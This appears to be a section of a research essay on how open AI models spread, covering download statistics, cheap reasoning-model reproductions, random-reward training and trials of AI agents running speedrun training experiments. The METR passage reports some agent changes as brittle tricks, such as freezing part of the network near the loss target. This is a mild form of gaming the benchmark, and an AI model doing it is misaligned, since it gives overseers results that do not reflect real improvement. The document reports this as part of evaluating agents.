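| Licence | Differs in 15% of cases, usually becoming less restrictive |
| Languages | Fewer listed, with a strong shift towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long, and automatically generated in about 30% of adapted models |

Some of the less restrictive licences may break the parent model's licence. The shift towards English is surprising if cheap access spreads a tool to new places, as cheap satellite images did. Part of the shift may reflect labelling, since someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English even if the model still handles other languages.

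Shared software could explain much of the resemblance between child models, because many people use the same training scripts, which fill in the same labels. The comparison covers only labels and documentation, not weights or training methods. The YaRN models were fine-tuned versions of Llama, so they would look like ordinary adaptations in a family tree even though they introduced a new method.

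### Whose models people download

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. They looked more closely at the 200 most downloaded models in each week, a group of 2,875 different models that accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. The table shows who made these models.

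| Developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Community groups | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Individuals gained most after Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out in August 2022. Thousands of people trained small adapters that made it draw in a particular style. This is good evidence that open weights and cheap fine-tuning brought in newcomers, and that other people wanted what they made.

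But many downloads credited to individuals and community groups are of companies' models converted to another format. Three groups that mainly convert and compress models received more than 22% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Their work lets people run models on ordinary computers, but it usually involves no new training. Longpre and colleagues also tried crediting each download to the developer of the original model, which they consider equally valid.

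Comparisons between countries have a similar problem. Models from Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of those recent downloads and models from American ones for 15.8%, but nearly 58% were of models from individuals or international groups, which the researchers did not assign to a country. Hugging Face (2026) put China's share over the past year at 41%, without explaining how it credited adapted models.

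By 2026, adaptations were concentrated on one family of models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked adaptations of about 1,500 leading open language models, excluding format conversions and anything with five or fewer downloads. The share of new adaptations based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Many people are therefore experimenting on closely related models.

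### Why uploads don't count experiments

The number of adapted models depends heavily on the definition. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen label. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that gives 151,448, growing by about 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026).

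Many of these uploads are not experiments. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. Qwen's own team published only 54 of these conversions. The total is equal to about 19% of the 151,448 derivatives. One training run can also lead to several uploads, such as a full model, an adapter and three compressed versions. Lambert and Brand attribute an apparent surge in June 2024 mostly to spam.

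Most real experiments are also never uploaded. More than 100 ablations led to one model, SmolLM3, and a student who tries 20 learning rates will probably share only the best result, if any. A count of uploads can therefore overstate or understate the number of experiments by an unknown amount.

### Why downloads don't measure value

By the summer of 2026, according to The AI Wire, 85.6% of Hugging Face's 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of all models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Even if only one model in a hundred were useful, there would be about 30,000 useful models, so the large number of rarely downloaded ones doesn't show that wide access has failed.

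A high download count also doesn't show that a model is important. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, and automated systems inflate the total, as they do for PyTorch. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automated tests keep downloading a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. In the first seven months of 2026, the most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads but only 5,156 likes. It turns sentences into numbers so that software can search them, and many programs load it without their users knowing. Download counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers.

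Links to working applications are a stricter measure of use. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) found that only 57,414 of about 2.56 million models, or 2.24%, were linked to a public application on Hugging Face. This count misses private and commercial uses. All of these measures track models, so none captures the value of a new training method such as Muon, which could save a company hundreds of thousands of dollars without adding any downloads.

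### Cheap copies of reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but kept the training method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, and explained how it had used reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the answers. Within weeks of each other, three small projects reported training reasoning models at costs between about $20 and $450.

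| Project | Starting model | Training | Cost of the reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | Under $30 |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 17,000 worked answers, mostly from the reasoning model QwQ | Under $450 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 worked answers from Google's Gemini | About $19 at $2.74 per GPU-hour |

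TinyZero came closest to repeating DeepSeek's method. Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley trained a model on puzzles that involve combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 (3 × 5 + 9). The model learned to try a combination, check it, and try another if it was wrong. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, only guessed, while versions with 1.5 billion or more learned to search. The experiment reproduced an important behaviour of R1 on one narrow game, but it did not reproduce R1's general ability.

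Sky-T1 and s1 were trained by ordinary fine-tuning to copy reasoning generated by other models. Training Sky-T1, also from Berkeley, took 19 hours on eight H100s. It scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 16.7% for its starting model and 40.0% for o1-preview. Its lead over o1-preview was one question out of 30. Sky-T1 did worse than o1-preview on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 56.8% compared with about 75%.

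In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less training, about 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They chose their 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality from a pool of about 59,000. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU-hours instead of seven and gave similar scores, while training on 1,000 random questions gave clearly worse scores on AIME. The project was partly a reproduction of o1, but it also introduced a small new technique called budget forcing. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, a program adds the word "Wait", which often leads it to check its work. Repeating this raised the AIME score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17.

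### What the quoted costs leave out

The largest missing cost is pretraining. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the 32-billion-parameter model would have needed

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

On efficiently used H100s at $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $6.6 million, roughly 350,000 times as much as the s1 run. TinyZero's smaller starting model would have cost about $600,000.

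Qwen's weights are free to download, so the low figures fairly reflect what these teams spent on the last step. They are misleading only if taken as the cost of creating a reasoning model from scratch. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1's success with 1,000 examples that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights. If so, the cheap training mostly taught the model when and how to use an ability it had gained in pretraining, which Alibaba paid for.

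Sky-T1 and s1 also depended on a second expensive model to write the worked answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with DeepSeek-R1's. The quoted costs exclude those models' development, the failed runs and the researchers' time. The s1 comparison run on all 59,000 questions would by itself cost about $1,080, more than 50 times as much as the final run.

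The three projects are therefore strong evidence that new methods spread quickly. TinyZero, for example, appeared within days of R1's release. The projects also gave many people a working example small enough to examine in detail, and the field learned more from the experiments that followed than from the projects themselves.

### Training with random rewards

In May 2025 Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues, mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tested what happens if the reward carries no information. The usual method has a model write several answers to each question. If answer i earns a reward r_i, training pushes the model towards or away from it in proportion to

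A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With accurate rewards, correct answers get positive values of A and wrong answers get negative ones. If a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong answers get the same average value of A, so the model should be unable to learn which answers are right.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam newer than the model.

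The review describes three competing explanations. Shao's team pointed to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is a 20% change, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 to be clipped, which is impossible, so clipping never stops it from rising. Random updates could therefore strengthen tendencies the model already has. Qwen tends to reason by writing out computer code, and its answers were more often correct when it did.

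Contamination is another possible explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that many of the problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, and training with any reward may have helped it recall them. On a new, uncontaminated benchmark, only accurate rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Qwen's technical report acknowledged possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

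A third group of researchers calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the result, and found gains from random rewards in some strong models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so the dispute is unresolved.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows how little it can take to bring out an existing ability. Its experiments trained OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of questions and rewarded its answers at random. The results depended sharply on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction apparently prompted the model to behave in ways that random updates could reinforce.

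These results cast doubt on any new reward method tested only on Qwen, because a useless reward might have produced much of the same gain. Many people adapt Qwen, so this could affect a lot of work. Researchers can address the problem by adding a run with random rewards and repeating the experiment on another family of models. At Tinker's prices, a random-reward run of the size priced earlier would cost about $333, the same as the main run.

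### Gains that shrank when others checked them

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested many of the new reasoning models using the same software and prompts, settings suited to each model, and repeated runs with different seeds. Most gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the original teams had reported, especially on AIME. Gains from fine-tuning on worked answers, the approach behind Sky-T1 and s1, held up better.

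Open-RS, one of the cheapest projects, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for $42 and reported 46.7% on the 2024 AIME, higher than o1-preview. In the new tests the model scored about 30%, hardly better than the 29% of the model it started from. DeepScaleR, which cost about $4,500 and started from the same model, had reported 43.1% and scored about 37% in the new tests. It did improve on the starting model, but by little more than half as much as reported.

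Small tests make such mistakes likely. A model with an even chance of getting each of 30 AIME questions right will average 50%, but its score on a single run has a standard deviation of about 9 points. If a team trains ten equally good versions, runs each once and reports the best score, that score should be about 14 points too high, based on the table of independent trials. Averaging ten runs of each version would cut the standard deviation to about 3 points. Almost any group could afford the extra runs, because running a finished 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 questions is very cheap.

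An understated starting score can also exaggerate a gain. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with other published tests of the same models. The papers, including the random-rewards study, had often reported lower scores than the models could achieve. If a model loses points because it writes its answers in the wrong format, training can raise its score by teaching it the right format without improving its mathematics. Qwen's gain from random rewards may therefore be smaller than 21.4 points.

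### Copying, adapting and testing

Copying and adapting a model are both forms of diffusion. Copies are fairly easy to recognise in Hugging Face's records. A GGUF conversion, for example, changes a model's format but not what it has learned. Adaptations are harder to identify because, although a new task or language in a model's labels suggests that someone has put it to a new use, a model can also gain a new use without any change in its labels.

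There is no label for an experiment that tests someone else's claim, and the result is often a paper or a blog post with no model to share. Such tests can still speed up progress without producing a new method, because they save other people from building on something that doesn't work. Suppose 100 groups each plan to spend $2,000 developing a published method, and there is a 50% chance that the method works only on Qwen. On average, they will waste $100,000 in total. A $700 test on another family of models that would catch the problem four times out of five saves them an average of $80,000, if they see the result before they start.

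Repeating the same test quickly becomes less useful. After one good test on Llama, a second on the same model mainly guards against mistakes, and a tenth adds almost nothing. A poor test, such as one that uses too small a model or the wrong learning rate, can even lead people to abandon a method that works. Choosing a different model, a newer benchmark or a better control is therefore more useful than running the same script again.

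Cheap access to computing is well suited to repeating small experiments. Testing a claim about fine-tuning takes an open model and a few hundred dollars, and large laboratories have little reason to publish checks of other people's small experiments. But testers get less credit than inventors, and a failed reproduction is easy to blame on the person who tried it. Many people who could afford such tests may never run them, and others may run them without publishing the results.

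## Training experiments run by AI agents

Renting a GPU is cheap, but using it well takes skill and patience, and AI agents can now supply some of both. A coding agent can edit a training program, run it, read the result and start again. At ten five-minute runs an hour, it can run 240 experiments a day on one H100 for about $66. At that rate, one person can run more trials in a week than a careful hobbyist might once have run in a year.

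### The experiment loop

Karpathy's autoresearch project, released in March 2026, is a simple example. SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching computing jobs, has a blog that describes the project's three files. One prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent can't change it. Another holds the model and the training code. The third is a page of plain instructions. The agent then repeats five steps:

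1. Propose a change, such as a lower learning rate or a wider model.
2. Edit the training code to make the change.
3. Train a small model for exactly five minutes.
4. Measure its validation loss in bits per byte.
5. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous code.

The time limit makes runs easy to compare, but it favours changes that improve the score within five minutes. When SkyPilot's agent tried deeper models, they crashed or did worse, because they completed too few training steps. Keeping any change that improves the score in one run also means keeping some that did so only by chance.

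Some critics said Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, an older family of programs that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that those programs were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). On Hacker News, however, he acknowledged that without more specific instructions the agent tends towards something like tuning settings.

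### Copying known records in 2025

A year earlier, agents struggled even to repeat what people had already done. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one NanoGPT speedrun record and asked them to match the next. The team, mostly at Meta, scored them by

fraction recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

where t_old and t_new are the training times of the two human records and t_agent is the agent's time. If people had cut the time from 5 minutes to 4 and the agent reached 4.6, it would recover 40% of the improvement.

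The benchmark had 19 such tasks, and the team carried out 6,840 agent runs with four models. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40% when it had an outline of the new code, and 46% in its best set-up, which added two written descriptions of the change. These agents were failing at diffusion, since the hints told them what to build. Errors also accumulated when o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

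### What autoresearch found

Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied to a larger model, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. On eight H100s that saves about $5 per run. One change corrected an oversight in Karpathy's code, which had not applied regularisation to one group of parameters. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The changes were probably not just lucky results, because they also worked on a larger model, although that model was still small.

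Other people soon repeated the exercise. Belio (2026), at the software company Red Hat, left an agent to work unattended for 24 hours. The agent ran 198 experiments, kept 29 changes and lowered the validation loss by 2.3%.

SkyPilot gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The agent submitted about 910 experiments, of which about 700 gave valid results, and improved the score from 1.003 bits per byte to 0.974. The first 200 experiments produced three-quarters of that gain, mostly by adjusting settings such as the batch size. The next 220 showed that a wider model worked better, and by the end of the run new experiments were adding almost nothing.

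Faster chips, rather than better recipes, could account for all of the 0.003 improvement in the best score after the first 420 experiments. Three of the 16 GPUs were H200s, which completed more training steps in five minutes than the H100s and scored about 0.005 better with the same recipe. The agent noticed this difference without being told, and began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the best ones on the H200s.

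### Prime Intellect's trial in May 2026

Prime Intellect, which builds tools for training models, ran the largest public trials. The trials used a separate track of the speedrun in which the model architecture and data are fixed. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the parameters' starting values and related settings such as the learning rate. The goal is to reach a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps.

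The time each step takes doesn't count, so a slow but effective optimizer can win, and people with slow chips can compete. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes using agents on this track with only one or two machines of older Nvidia GPUs (A40s).

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on the speedrun. They carried out about 10,000 training runs on roughly 14,000 H200-hours of otherwise idle computing, worth about $38,000 even at the H100 price. The public record was 3,225 steps when they started, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*. By the end, human contestants had lowered it to 2,990, while Claude had reached 2,930 and Codex 2,950.

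Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check the agents' progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude was told to continue, but it repeatedly concluded that it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions. In its first session it was idle for about 22 hours. Codex rarely stopped, but it sometimes spent hours searching the same settings. It also ended some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, which can make a good idea look bad.

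Both agents kept adding components to their recipes and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. When Claude checked thoroughly near the end and retuned some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps.

### Eighteen models without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes a larger trial, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from a training recipe that took 3,290 steps to reach a loss of 3.28, and were told only that a better one existed. For an improvement to count, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, with random seeds it could not choose, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss was 3.28 would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

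The best human result at the time was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect reports how much of the gap each agent closed:

closed = (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap (564 of 690 steps). The table uses the same formula for the results after 24 hours.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Closed after 24 hours | Best result, in steps | Closed at the end | Length of run, in days |
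|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 40.6% | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 35.5% | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 23.9% | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 15.9% | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 18.8% | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The final results are not a fair ranking, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one beyond the first day. Fable 5's best run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's. After 24 hours the two were 35 steps apart, less than the typical difference of about 54 between two runs of the same model, so the one-day results can't show which is better, though both were far ahead of GPT-5.5. Newer models may also have an advantage because they learned about more of the published methods in training.

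Extra time brought steadily smaller returns. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on its first day and 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days. The whole run took about 1,670 GPU-hours, worth about $4,600 at the H100 price, of which the first day accounted for about $530.

GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps in the May trial, as the model behind Codex, and a worse 3,234 in the August trial. In May it had far more time and computing, help from staff, and access to other contestants' methods and Claude's results. The comparison can't show how much each advantage mattered, but the worse result in August is a reason not to credit the May record to the agent alone.

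### Whether the agents invented anything

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the August runs. The successful recipes rescaled gradients in better ways, limited the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, or averaged the weights near the end of training. These all resemble published techniques, which the best runs combined and tuned unusually well.

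Almost every model found the same ideas, but the stronger ones mainly differed by experimenting more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed components that had stopped helping and returned to rejected ideas after the recipe changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt performance separately but improved it together. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one unlucky run or a mistake in their own code. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful form of normalisation for such reasons.

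One of Kimi K3's experiments shows that an agent can analyse a method in depth without improving it. Kimi K3 wrote a small simulation of Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration and found coefficients that brought the singular values within 0.1% of 1, while the usual coefficients leave them between about 0.7 and 1.1. In real training, the new coefficients gave a slightly worse loss, which fits Jordan's finding that this precision matters little.

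One session of the May trial tested invention directly by requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude's eventual record used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. Claude came across the variant only after staff restarted the agent.

Prime Intellect can't tell whether the lack of new ideas comes from the models or from the task, which leaves little to change apart from the optimizer. Tests that give agents more freedom have had mixed results. *NanoGPT-Bench*, from the AI company Intology, reports that agents working on the main speedrun recovered only 9.3% of human progress and used most of their computing for tuning. Daniel Vaughan's *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) describes a test on ten other training projects, in which agents with four hours on a GPU sometimes improved the training method, but not reliably.

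A specialised system from the company Recursive did better. AI Engineer (2026) reports that the system cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5, and reached the previous best score on Karpathy's small model 1.3 times as fast. Its method for that model was partly to feed information about pairs and triples of adjacent tokens into the attention calculation, extending an idea that speedrun contestants had already used for pairs.

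Agents can also find mistakes. In METR's review of the speedrun, an agent called Station discovered that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

### Agents compared with paid human work

To compare agents with people, METR (2026) estimated how much human work it takes to improve the main speedrun. Interviews with two leading contestants, and an AI system's estimates for the other records, suggested about 16 hours for each 1% cut in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

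METR then gave six agents access to 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 each, including GPU time. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests. Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equal to one or two typical human contributions. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of their ideas but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some of the rest were brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network when the loss was almost at the target.

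METR estimates that Opus 4.8 was cheaper than human labour for budgets up to about $3,300, and that people were cheaper beyond that. This threshold is very uncertain, and falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 for each 1%.

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which let agents use all 32 GPUs continuously. The two human contestants set 25 records between them, and each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing for all of theirs. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and they tested most ideas on one GPU.

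### More participants or a bigger advantage for large laboratories

Agents could reduce the skill needed to run training experiments, which would let more people run them. One of METR's contestants spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process, and an agent can now do much of that work. VentureBeat describes someone in marketing and growth at a cryptocurrency company who had an agent run 35 experiments overnight on a Mac Mini, which few people in that job could have done by hand. Of the 35 experiments, 26 failed or crashed, but the successful ones showed that simplifying the model improved it.

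OSSInsight's *54,000 Stars in 19 Days* (2026) records how quickly autoresearch became popular on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that many people are interested, but not that anyone ran an experiment.

More participants may not bring more variety. If almost every model produces the same ideas, a thousand people who give the same agent the same instructions will mostly repeat each other's work. People can still contribute unusual problems and private data. Kahn gives the example of Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, who used autoresearch on internal company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. An outsider could not have made this useful adaptation, but it applied existing ideas to a new problem rather than discovering new ones.

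The opposing argument is that agents make compute the scarce input again. If labour and compute are complements, the number of ideas a group can test still depends on its chips, even when research labour is cheap. In SkyPilot's trial, the GPUs cost nearly 30 times as much as the agent. SkyPilot estimated that a single GPU would have taken 72 hours to reach the score that 16 GPUs reached in eight hours. Agents also increase demand for GPUs, which has already pushed up rental prices.

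Large labs have far more chips and may have stronger unreleased models. The gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggests how much a better model could help. Karpathy expects every frontier lab to use groups of agents to tune small models and then test the best ideas at increasing scales.

The trials support only part of this argument. More GPUs made SkyPilot's search much faster, but by the end the search was finding almost no further improvements. METR likewise expects that cheaper experiments would barely increase the largest speed-up its agents could find. So on small problems, a laboratory's extra chips may soon stop helping unless its agents also have better ideas. Extra chips should matter more for methods whose benefits appear only in large models, but none of these trials tested such methods.

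Both effects could also occur together, with more people running experiments while a larger share of discoveries comes from the laboratories. Several observations would help to show how strong each effect is:

- **The same agent with different numbers of GPUs.** Steady gains from 8 to 64 to 512 GPUs would support the view that compute is scarce. If results level off early, the quality of the agent matters more.
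- **Beginners and experts with the same agent and budget.** If beginners do nearly as well, agents really have replaced much of the skill. If experts do far better, human judgement is still scarce.
- **Contest records that include GPU-hours.** Ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. Wider participation should spread the gains among more people with small budgets, while a compute advantage should concentrate them among the biggest spenders.
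- **Unreleased models on the same task.** A laboratory could publish what its best internal model achieved with a fixed budget, alongside the best public model of the same date. A large gap that persists would mean that outsiders are always working with weaker researchers.
- **Methods that large companies adopt.** If people with small budgets and public agents keep producing methods as useful as Muon, they are contributing to discovery. If companies find nearly all such methods internally, outsiders are mainly adapting what already exists.
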